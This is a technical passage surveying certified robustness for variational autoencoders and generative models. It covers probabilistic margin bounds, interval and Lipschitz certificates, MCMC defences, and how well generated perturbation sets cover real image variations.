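A classifier's label can stay constant over a whole ball of images. A VAE's reconstruction changes at least slightly with almost any change to the input, and it varies randomly even when the input stays the same. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore proposed a weaker requirement. A model $f$ with random outputs is $r$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ if

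$$P(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r) > P(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > r).$$

For a VAE, Camuto and colleagues require that the output under a perturbation be more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of $G(\mu(x))$, the reconstruction of the mean code. The margin $R^r(x)$ is the length below which every perturbation meets this requirement.

Let $p$ be the probability that encoder noise alone keeps the reconstruction within $r$ when nobody has altered the image. If $p$ is above one half, the margin satisfies

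$$R^r(x) \ge \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F},$$

up to an error that vanishes for small perturbations. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise in any latent coordinate. $J$ is the Jacobian of the encoder mean with respect to the pixels, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The numerator comes from the randomised smoothing argument, with the encoder's own noise replacing the added noise. The worst-case boundary is flat and perpendicular to the least noisy coordinate. Dividing by the Jacobian's norm converts the latent distance into a pixel distance. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $\|J\|_F = 2$, the margin is at least 0.064.

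The decoder affects the bound through $p$. If the decoder is steep, ordinary encoder noise already throws many reconstructions beyond $r$, and once $p$ falls to one half there is no margin left. Suppose the noise in latent coordinate $i$ typically moves the image a distance $s_i$. Camuto and colleagues derive the condition

$$r > \sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2},$$

again for small noise. They call it necessary, but their proof uses Markov's inequality and only shows that it is sufficient. With a single coordinate, $r = 0.68\,s_1$ is already enough, less than half the value in the formula.

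More encoder noise does not necessarily make a VAE more robust, although the bound seems to imply that it does. In an example with one pixel, $r = 1$, and an encoder mean and decoder that both have slope 1, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.99 to 0.85, because $p$ falls. The true margin is almost exactly 1 at both noise levels. For a fixed linear decoder, noise gives no protection. It probably helps mostly during training, because a decoder that changes abruptly between neighbouring codes reconstructs badly when the codes are noisy.

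This fits the experiments, in which Camuto and colleagues retrained their models at each noise level. When they added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation, the measured margins on MNIST grew. They also tested $\beta$-VAEs, which multiply the KL term in the training objective by $\beta$. They prove that the best distribution over codes is then

$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta},$$

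so a large $\beta$ weakens the influence of the image and leaves more noise. For example, if the prior has variance 1 and the image alone would narrow the code to a variance of 1/99, the standard deviation is 0.10 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.30 with $\beta = 10$. In trained models, raising $\beta$ increased the noise, shrank the Jacobian and enlarged the margins. Too high a value ruins the reconstructions, and the margin disappears.

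The bound is closer to an estimate than to a certificate. It ignores a perturbation's effect on the encoder's noise level, although attacks on the mean did most of the damage in the experiments. It also treats the encoder as linear near $x$. For a ReLU encoder this is exact as long as the perturbation stays in the same linear region, but the size of that region would have to be checked. In addition, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. The bound is also looser than necessary, because the largest singular value of $J$ could replace $\|J\|_F$. For the 20-dimensional codes used on MNIST, this would enlarge the margin by a factor of up to 4.5.

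### Bounding the likelihood with intervals

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, certify a VAE's training objective, which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood the model assigns to an image. The attacker tries to make a normal image look unlikely by changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. If the certified value is $\alpha$, then

$$\log p(x + \delta) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

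The calculation sends intervals through the whole autoencoder. It starts with the range of each pixel and computes ranges for the encoder's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each latent coordinate, the KL term is

$$\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1).$$

$\mu^2$ is convex in $\mu$, and $\sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2$ is convex in $\sigma^2$, so each has its maximum at an endpoint of its variable's interval. If $\mu$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6 and $\sigma^2$ between 0.5 and 0.8, the worst case is $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, and the term is at most 0.28.

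For the reconstruction term, the method draws random noise $\eta$ and forms the code $\mu + \sigma\eta$. It bounds this code with intervals and passes them through the decoder to get an upper bound on the squared difference between the attacked image and its reconstruction. This bound holds for each draw of the noise, but its average over all possible draws has to be estimated, so in practice the certificate is statistical.

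Condessa and Kolter limit the loss of precision by training the VAE to maximise the certified value. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had shown that classifiers trained against interval bounds can adapt until the bounds become tight.

The table gives the average objective on test images for models with two convolutional layers in the encoder and two in the decoder. Higher values are better. "Certified" is the value guaranteed under attack at the radius used in training, measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

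| Training radius | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.02 | −34.0 | −39.2 | −97.4 | −132.1 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

Training for robustness worsens performance moderately on MNIST. For ten test digits, an attack of radius 0.1 lowered the ordinary VAE's objective from −28.3 to −114.0, but the objective of the model trained at radius 0.1 fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. The latter value is close to the certified average of −54.5, so the bound is probably fairly tight. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, the gap between the two columns grows to 158 at the largest radius, and images sampled from the more robust models become blurs.

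The certificate also limits the reconstruction error, because a large error would lower the objective and the KL term, which is never negative, could not offset it. This limit is loose because the certificate bounds only the sum of the two terms. The proof covers only attacks that make normal images look unlikely. Condessa and Kolter leave open the opposite problem, in which an attacker makes a strange image look likely to get it past an anomaly detector.

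For latent certificates, the intermediate intervals may be more useful than the final result. The range for $\mu$ is a latent box containing the mean code of every image in the pixel ball. If a verifier proved that a classifier is correct on everything decoded from that box, the proof would cover the mean reconstruction of every image in the ball. Condessa and Kolter don't try this, and it would work only if the box were small enough for the verifier to handle.

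### Choosing the radius before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) build the guarantee into the network in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*. They require the distance between the reconstructions of $x$ and $x + \delta$, each using its own random code, to be at most $r$ with probability above a chosen level $\gamma$.

Suppose the encoder mean has Lipschitz constant $b$, the decoder has Lipschitz constant $a$, and the encoder's noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviations $\sigma$ for every image. The reconstructions stay within $r$ of each other if the codes stay within $r/a$. The means of the two codes are at most $b\|\delta\|$ apart, and the noise adds at most $4\|\sigma\|^2$ to the average squared distance. (The exact figure is $2\|\sigma\|^2$, so the bound gives away a little here.) Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large distance, and the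 requirement holds for every image and every perturbation shorter than

$$m_1 = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}.$$

A sharper tail bound for Gaussian noise gives another radius, $m_2$, which has no simple formula. Both are valid, so the larger one counts. If the noise level depends on the image, a similar result holds with a separate radius for each image. (The published formula for that case has $\|\sigma\|$ in one place where its proof has $\|\sigma\|^2$. This understates the radius if $\|\sigma\|$ is below 1.)

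Without noise, $m_1$ depends on the two Lipschitz constants only through their product. Dividing every latent code by ten makes the encoder ten times less sensitive and the decoder ten times more sensitive, but doesn't change the VAE as a whole. So a small $b$ alone is not evidence that an autoencoder is robust.

Barrett and colleagues control the Lipschitz constants by making each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it can't stretch distances, and then multiplying its output by a fixed factor. For example, three layers with a factor of 1.71 each give a network with a constant of 5. The networks use an activation that sorts small groups of values instead of ReLUs, which would restrict what such networks can learn.

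Their tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, used $r = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. They show the certified radii in graphs, but the theorem makes it possible to calculate examples. With ten latent coordinates, $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$ and the same constant for encoder and decoder, the guaranteed radii are:

| Lipschitz constant | Radius at $\gamma = 0.5$ | Radius at $\gamma = 0.95$ |
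|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 | none |
| 12 | 0.04 | none |

A radius of 0.22 allows every pixel of an MNIST image to change by about two brightness levels. The theorem's guarantee within this radius is weak. A distance of 8 is equivalent to switching 64 pixels from black to white, and completely erasing a typical MNIST digit changes the image by only about 9.4. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the reconstruction may still exceed the distance of 8 almost half the time.

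The true guarantee may be much stronger. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, so unless the implementation compensates, the decoder's actual Lipschitz constant is at most a quarter of the nominal one. For the network with constant 5, this would raise the radius at $\gamma = 0.5$ from 0.22 to about 1.1.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the actual margins with maximum-damage attacks, which look for the perturbation that changes the reconstruction most. Every estimate was above the guaranteed radius, but this is more a check for mistakes than independent support for the theorem, since a weak attack would overestimate the margin. On average, the constrained VAEs had larger estimated margins than a standard VAE on the same images. The amount of encoder noise had much less effect than the Lipschitz constants, as one would expect if noise gives little protection by itself.

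The constraint makes reconstructions worse, and a smaller constant makes them worse still. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much, and with larger ones the networks were about as robust as standard VAEs. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior distribution, so codes drawn from the prior often fell where the decoder had received little training. This is a problem for latent certificates, which may cover paths through such regions, but giving the KL term more weight reduced the problem.

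These constants hold everywhere and are known before training, whereas Jordan and Dimakis compute Lipschitz bounds for an already trained generator over a limited latent set. The experiments were small, with fully connected networks trained on a 2017 laptop.

### Defences without a certificate

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) leaves the VAE unchanged and corrects the latent code after encoding. An attacked image of a 7 still looks like a 7. If the encoder maps it to the code of a 2, the decoder can be used to detect the mistake, because a code that decodes to a 7 fits the pixels much better. Suppose the model treats pixel errors as Gaussian with variance 1, and the attacked image is at distance 4 from a reconstructed 7 and 10 from a reconstructed 2. The log-likelihood is then higher under the 7's code by $\frac12(100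 - 16) = 42$, which makes the image about $10^{18}$ times more likely under that code.

The correction uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It starts from the encoder's code and takes random steps guided by the gradient of $p(x^a|z)\,p(z)$, where $x^a$ is the attacked image. These steps tend to move the code towards values that explain the image well. The method needs no retraining, but every image requires many passes through the decoder.

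Kuzina and colleagues prove that the distribution of corrected codes differs from the encoder's distribution for the clean image by at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks to zero as the number of correction steps grows. The second measures how badly the encoder approximates the ideal distribution of codes for the clean image, and more steps don't reduce it. The third vanishes as the attack gets smaller, but the theorem doesn't give its size for any particular attack, so it doesn't provide a certified radius.

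In tests on three MNIST-style datasets and CelebA, Kuzina and colleagues report that their correction clearly outperformed earlier defences, which didn't generalise well from one dataset to another. However, they assume the attacker knows the encoder but has no access to the correction. An attacker who knows about the correction could look for images that still mislead the VAE after the random steps. Barrett and colleagues want a proof mainly because better attacks have broken promising defences for other kinds of model.

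Another defence is to train the encoder and decoder to agree with each other. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that encoding a VAE's decoded image doesn't reliably recover the original code, and that this training made the codes less sensitive to attacks. The mismatch also means that, with an ordinary VAE, a certificate for a code $z$ may not apply to the code obtained by encoding the image $G(z)$. The normalising flow in LASSI doesn't have this problem.

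### Autoencoders inside latent diffusion models

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion denoise latent codes instead of pixels. Before the model edits a photograph, an encoder turns it into a code, so an attack on the encoder can alter what the model edits. The original Stable Diffusion encodes a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels as 16,384 numbers. Condessa and Kolter experimented on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and Barrett and colleagues on images of at most 28 by 28.

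Developers usually give the KL term a very small weight in these autoencoders to keep reconstructions sharp. The results for $\beta$-VAEs suggest that this should make them easier to attack, since a low $\beta$ leaves little noise and does little to keep the encoder's Jacobian small. But this extrapolates from small models, and reconstructing large photographs may affect the encoder in other ways.

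Image size alone doesn't rule out a Lipschitz certificate. If $r$ grows so that the allowed error per pixel stays the same, the guaranteed change per pixel hardly depends on the resolution. It is hard, though, to keep the Lipschitz constants low in a deep network that also has to reproduce fine detail. For an autoencoder trained without constraints on these constants, multiplying the layers' constants quickly gives a useless bound. If each of 30 layers can double a distance, the product is about a billion for the encoder alone. Interval bounds also widen from layer to layer unless training has kept them tight.

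It is unclear whether anyone has certified an autoencoder of this size. Centre smoothing looks like the most practical option, because it needs only the network's outputs and works for outputs as large as images. It could bound how much a small pixel change alters the reconstruction from a smoothed version of the autoencoder. The guarantee would be statistical, and each image would need many passes through the encoder and decoder.

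## What does a certificate mean when the generator is imperfect?

Limiting an encoder's sensitivity keeps the certified region near the right latent code, but the images decoded from that region can still differ from what a camera would record. Let $R(x)$ be the set of real variations of an image $x$, such as photographs of the same street sign under different amounts of snow, and let $S(x)$ be the set of generated ones. The verifier proves that the classifier is correct on $S(x)$, but the user needs it to be correct on $R(x)$.

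### Missing images, unreal images and changed labels

The two sets can differ in three ways, with different consequences:

| Mismatch | If the proof succeeds | If the verifier finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| $S(x)$ lacks some real variations | The classifier may fail on the missing images | The failure is genuine |
| $S(x)$ contains unreal images | The proof still covers the real images in $S(x)$ | The failure may be on an image that never occurs |
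| The true label changes within $S(x)$ | The classifier is wrong on some certified images | The classifier may be right |

False assurance can therefore result from real images missing from $S(x)$, and false alarms from unreal images in it. Images in $S(x)$ whose correct label differs from that of $x$ can cause either problem. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. If $S(x)$ includes the whole rotation, a proof that the classifier always outputs "6" also proves that it misclassifies a 9, and no verifier can certify a classifier that classifies both digits correctly.

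Unrealistic images can distort a quantitative certificate, though they can't invalidate a deterministic proof. Suppose 20% of a latent path decodes to unrealistic images, and the classifier is correct on all of those but on only 75% of the rest. The certified fraction is then 80%, which overstates the classifier's accuracy on realistic images by five percentage points.

Wong and Kolter argue that a perturbation set for attacks should generally be too large rather than too small. They set its radius to that of the smallest latent ball containing the mean codes of all the shifted images in a validation set.

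### The easiest generator to certify

Suppose training fails so badly that the generator returns the same image $c$ for every code. Then $S(x) = \{c\}$, and a verifier can certify any classifier that labels $c$ correctly, however large the latent set is. The proof is sound, and a complete verifier would always find it, so GCert's completeness can't extend beyond the images its generator produces.

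A learned perturbation set can fail in a similar way if the decoder ignores the code and copies the clean photograph $x$. The share of certified images then equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and every correctly classified photograph has an unlimited certified radius, so this generator would rank first if we compared generators by certified radius.

Partial failures are harder to notice. A fog generator might whiten the sky but never obscure the ship in front of it. Its samples would look like foggy photographs, and the certified radii might be large, but the verifier would never test the classifier on a ship that is hard to see.

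### Adding a buffer for the generator's error

A proof can carry over to real images if the generator's error has a known limit. Suppose that for every real variation $x'$ in $R(x)$ there is a code $z$ in the latent set $Z$ with $\|x' - G(z)\| \le \beta$. Instead of the usual property, we verify

$$f(G(z) + e) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } e \text{ with } \|e\| \le \beta.$$

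For any real variation $x'$, choose a code $z$ within the limit and let $e = x' - G(z)$. Then $\|e\| \le \beta$ and $G(z) + e = x'$, so $f(x') = y$. So the certificate covers all of $R(x)$, even if the generator can't reproduce any real image exactly.

A standard verifier can treat $e$ as an extra input, but this adds as many input dimensions as the image has pixel values. A Lipschitz bound requires less computation. If the correct class leads every other class by at least $M$ on $S(x)$, and this lead changes by at most $L$ per unit of pixel distance, the property holds whenever $L\beta < M$. With $M = 1.5$ and $L = 2$, the property holds for any $\beta$ below 0.75.

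The buffer deals only with missing images. It also adds many unrealistic images to the certified set, because most choices of $e$ look like noise, and it may add images whose correct label is different.

The buffer also has to be wide. The three decoders that Hanspal and Lomuscio placed in front of a classifier for 64-by-64-pixel faces had errors of 0.051 to 0.064 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. If these are root-mean-square errors, even 0.05 over $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ values gives a Euclidean distance of

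$$0.05 \times \sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 5.5,$$

or about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result was for changes of length up to 0.5, so the buffer would have to be more than five times as wide.

Limiting the error of each pixel separately doesn't solve the problem. The largest error in an image is at least as big as its root-mean-square error, so this kind of buffer must be at least 0.025 on a 0-to-1 scale, and probably much larger near edges. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports deterministic proofs for small sigmoid networks with pixel changes of 0.012 to 0.015. Larger radii may have been certified, but these suggest how much a verifier would have to improve.

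The errors above are averages, but $\beta$ has to hold for the worst real variation. The distance also grows with resolution. Hanspal and Lomuscio placed decoders in front of a classifier for 128-by-128-pixel faces and got errors of 0.06 to 0.07, which correspond to distances of 13 to 16 when pixel values run from −1 to 1.

More realistic images don't necessarily allow a much narrower buffer. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones, with lower values indicating a closer resemblance. From the smallest decoder for 64-by-64-pixel faces to the ResNet-18 decoder, the FID fell from 219 to 90, but the error per value fell only from 0.064 to 0.051.

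The buffer might be easier to certify if it is measured in the classifier's own features. As before, let $\phi$ be the early layers and $h$ the rest. If every real variation has features within $\beta_\phi$ of $\phi(G(z))$ for some $z$ in $Z$, it is enough to prove that $h(\phi(G(z)) + e) = y$ whenever $\|e\| \le \beta_\phi$. The early layers may discard fine texture that decoders reproduce badly, but they may also magnify small errors, and $\beta_\phi$ would need a new measurement for every classifier.

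### What training guarantees about the error

Wong and Kolter analyse when a conditional VAE makes the error small. They define two properties for a clean image $x$ and a real shifted version $\tilde{x}$. The set $S(x)$ has the necessary subset property at error $\eta$ if it contains an image within $\eta$ of $\tilde{x}$. Attacks and proofs rely on this property. The set has the sufficient likelihood property if the model, averaged over random codes from the latent ball, gives $\tilde{x}$ at least a chosen likelihood. This matters when developers sample the set to create extra training images.

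Their theorems assume that training has succeeded for the given pair. Codes drawn from the encoder must reconstruct $\tilde{x}$ with an average squared error of at most $D$. In each latent coordinate $i$, the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's must be at most $K_i/2$. The theorems also assume Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates.

Choose a share $1 - \alpha$, and let $r$ be the radius of the ball that contains this share of a standard Gaussian in the latent space. The first theorem guarantees a code $z$ with

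$$\left\|\frac{z - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right\| \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \|G(x, z) - \tilde{x}\|^2 \le \frac{D}{1-\alpha},$$

where $B$ depends on the $K_i$ and approaches 1 as they approach 0.

The error bound has a short proof. The ball of radius $r$ around the encoder's mean, measured in units of its spread, contains a share $1 - \alpha$ of its codes. If every code in the ball had a squared error above $D/(1-\alpha)$, the average over all codes would exceed $D$. At least one code in the ball therefore has a squared error of at most $D/(1-\alpha)$. The rest of the proof bounds the distance from this code to the centre that the prior network predicts. The square root bounds the distance between the encoder's mean and that centre, and $B$ allows for a difference in spread.

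The second theorem bounds the average squared error over random codes within radius $r$ by $HD/(1-\alpha)$. The factor $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$, so this bound can be much looser.

These results don't provide a $\beta$ for every real variation, because a low average loss on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a low loss on a new pair. The latent radius in the theorem can also be larger than the radius in use. For a model of rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits with 128 latent coordinates, the average KL divergence was 22.2. Even in the most favourable case, where the divergence is spread evenly over the coordinates, the theorem's radius at $\alpha = 0.5$ is about 23. Wong and Kolter's set has a radius of 14, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good match inside it, although their search did find matches there.

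The theorems also don't limit how strange the other images in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a triangular spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the average error under a Gaussian goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. With $a = 100$ and the spike at the centre of a one-dimensional Gaussian, a thousand random codes would all miss it about 92% of the time. A deterministic verifier has to cover every code, so the spike could make it fail.

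Their measurements on CIFAR-10 corruptions show a similar contrast. The closest generated image had an average error of 0.005 and a random one 0.029, but an attack that searched the set for images unlike the real one reached 0.17. A large maximum error isn't necessarily a fault, since two opposite rotations of the same digit should look very different.

They also trained the model on random pixel noise, for which the true perturbation set is a known pixel ball. The closest image their search found had an error of 0.25, and a random sample from the learned set had an error of 0.32, so the model had captured little of any particular noise pattern. For rotated, scaled and shifted digits, the two errors were 0.11 and 0.54. A short code seems to represent changes with a few underlying causes much better than changes that are independent in every pixel.

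### Estimating coverage from held-out images

Training doesn't guarantee a value of $\beta$, so we have to measure coverage, the share of real variations that lie within $\beta$ of the generated set. We fix $Z$ and $\beta$, collect real variations that weren't used in training or in choosing these values, and search $Z$ for a code whose output lies within $\beta$ of each variation. If the search misses such a code, we underestimate coverage, so the error is conservative.

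If the true coverage is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent variations are all covered is $p^n$. Suppose all of 300 are covered. A coverage below

$$0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.990$$

would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so coverage is at least 99.0% with 95% confidence. With three misses, the bound falls to about 97.4%. Showing 99.9% coverage takes 2,995 variations without a miss. When there are misses, the calculation uses the same one-sided binomial bound that Wong and Kolter use for randomised smoothing.

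The variations have to be independent. Wong and Kolter's lighting data show each scene under 25 lighting conditions, so 12 scenes would supply 300 photographs, but photographs of the same scene are likely to succeed or fail together. If we count scenes instead, and all 12 are covered under every lighting condition, we can conclude only that the model fully covers at least 78% of scenes. The estimate also applies only to the distribution that produced the test images, so we can't use photographs from a mild winter to estimate coverage in a blizzard.

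A buffered proof and 99.0% coverage together imply, with 95% confidence, that the classifier is correct on at least 99.0% of these variations. Direct testing can give the same result without a generator or a proof. If the classifier labels all 300 real variations correctly, its accuracy on that distribution is at least 99.0%, with the same confidence.

The proof adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each covered variation occurs. If thick fog becomes ten times as common, the old test result no longer applies, but the proof still holds for every covered foggy image. It also holds if an attacker picks the worst of the covered images. The coverage estimate, however, can become wrong when these frequencies change, because the uncovered 1% could consist entirely of thick fog.

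### What generators leave out

The omissions researchers have found are often large, recognisable objects. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the area each class occupied in the two sets. A GAN trained on images of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

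For bedrooms, "Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" combined the differences between generated and real images into a single distance. It was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Better models therefore seem to omit less, but even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The tests covered GANs from 2019 and earlier, so they can't show how much newer generators omit.

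Bau and colleagues also examined individual photographs. Finding the best latent code for a photograph was too difficult with these deep GANs, so they searched for the best activations at an intermediate layer. The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an object, the whole generator can't either. People and fences were missing entirely from the reconstructions rather than distorted.

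Such omissions are particularly misleading for certification because the images still look realistic. A street-scene generator with the same fault would produce convincing streets without pedestrians. A classifier could misread a traffic sign whenever a pedestrian stands beside it, and a proof over these streets would not reveal the error.

A trained GAN can omit some kinds of image because the discriminator mainly penalises unconvincing images during training. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a theoretical result that discriminators of moderate size can't in general detect such omissions.

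VAE training penalises the decoder for every image it reconstructs badly, but the penalty for omitting a small, rare detail can be too low for the model to learn it. Suppose glasses change 100 pixel values by 0.25 each and appear in 2% of photographs. If the model treats pixel errors as Gaussian with variance 1, as Wong and Kolter's does, leaving out the glasses worsens the training objective by about 0.06 per photograph on average. Always encoding whether glasses are present would worsen it by about 0.10, even with the most efficient code. Training therefore favours a model without glasses.

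Reducing the latent radius can also remove whole kinds of variation from a learned set. Wong and Kolter's set for CIFAR-10 corruptions has a full radius of 28. At radius 5, it contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. A certificate for "common corruptions" at this radius would cover almost none of the weather corruptions.

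For changes of pose, Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the codes of real intermediate images lie from the latent path. They divided each distance by the square root of the number of coordinates and reported the results only as a histogram. A normalised distance of 0.3 would mean that coordinates typically differ by about 0.3, in a latent space where their spread is about 1. This may be small for a generative model, but a latent ball containing such a code would need a radius at least 30 times the 0.01 they could verify in 32 dimensions. The distances are between codes, not images, so they don't provide a value for $\beta$.

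### Scores for realism and coverage

Several scores for generative models measure missing images and unrealistic ones separately. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, proposed two numbers because a single score such as FID can't distinguish between these failures. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that are realistic, and recall is the share of real images that the generator can produce. Low precision leads to false alarms in verification, while low recall leads to false assurance, so recall matters more for whether a successful proof can be trusted.

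*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates recall by drawing a ball around each generated image that reaches its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it lies in any of these balls. This can greatly overestimate coverage when a few generated images are outliers. Suppose images are points on a line, the generated ones lie at 0, 1 and 100, and $k = 1$. The ball around 100 has radius 99, so real images at 48, 50 and 52 count as covered, although each is at least 47 away from the nearest generated image.

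*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) avoids this problem by drawing the balls around the real images instead. In the example, each real image has a neighbour 2 away, and none of the resulting balls contains a generated image, so the score is zero. The paper calls this score "coverage", but the score doesn't use a fixed distance $\beta$, because each ball's size depends on how densely the real images are packed.

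Recall can also fail to detect that a generator rarely produces some kinds of image. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) simulated a generator of handwritten digits that produced a single digit more and more often. Standard precision and recall didn't change until the other digits had disappeared completely. Ignoring frequency would be acceptable for a deterministic proof over the whole latent space, which depends only on which images the generator can produce. But most certificates cover a small part of the latent space, which may exclude the codes for the rarer images.

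These scores also compare whole collections of images. A face generator could have perfect recall because it produces every pose on one face or another, yet be unable to turn the face in a particular photograph. A certificate for $x$ requires the generator to cover $R(x)$. Wong and Kolter's search for the closest match to a real shifted image is therefore more relevant, as is the recall that Katz and colleagues measured for each aircraft state.

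### Can people validate a learned specification?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that people can inspect counterexamples to see whether the generator or the classifier is at fault. A faulty generator may need more training data in the region of the counterexample. If the proof succeeds, users learn that the classifier is robust on a large class of images.

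Robey, one of four joint first authors of that study, includes it in his thesis. He accepts that the conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorems may not hold in practice, and proposes that people validate both the learned shifts and the counterexamples. He points out that mismatches between specifications and reality are common throughout formal verification, and that verification teams in industry keep revising specifications with product teams.

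Inspecting counterexamples works well for finding unreal images and changed labels. If a counterexample is a face with three eyes, the error is in the generator, whereas an ordinary face seen from the side probably indicates an error in the classifier. Verification through an invertible head is harder to check this way because its counterexamples are often spurious once decoded.

Inspecting counterexamples can't reveal an image that the generator can't produce. A proof succeeds only when no latent code makes the classifier fail, so there is no counterexample to look at. People can inspect random samples instead, but as Bau and colleagues note, samples show only what a generator can produce. To spot such a gap, someone looking through a thousand realistic faces would have to notice that none of them wears glasses.

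Repairing the generator after each false alarm can increase false assurance. Every unrealistic counterexample is a reason to narrow the latent set or retrain the generator, which tends to make the next proof easier, but nothing in this process prompts anyone to add images missing from the generator's output. As a sensible safeguard, Katz and colleagues checked that recall had barely changed after they narrowed their latent range to remove artefacts.

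A more direct test is to train a classifier to fail on faces with glasses and then try to certify it. If a sound verifier succeeds, the certified set contains no faces with glasses that trigger the failure. Software testers similarly insert known bugs to see whether their tests detect them. Planting a fault this way only finds omissions that someone has thought to look for.

Omissions are hardest to detect when the generator and the classifier learn from the same data. Suppose a collection of street photographs contains no signs partly covered by snow. On real roads, such signs make up 5% of the variations, and the classifier mislabels 40% of them but nothing else. The generator can't produce these signs, so the proofs succeed. Coverage and accuracy are both perfect on held-out photographs from the same collection, but the classifier's accuracy on real roads is 98%. The classifier is most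 likely to fail on images unlike its training data, which are also the images the generator is most likely to lack.

Fijalkow and Gupta describe the examples from a generative model as "representative", but at best they represent the model's training data. Training the generator and the classifier on separate collections, and testing coverage on a third, would make a shared gap less likely. All three could still lack the same kinds of scene, perhaps because few people take photographs in a blizzard.

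A classifier can still be accurate outside the certified set. Wong and Kolter adversarially trained a classifier inside their learned set, then tested it on Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation, all of which were absent from the training data. Its accuracy was 89.9%, close to its 90.3% on the corruptions used to train the generator. The certificate doesn't cover these new images, so only testing can establish this kind of generalisation.
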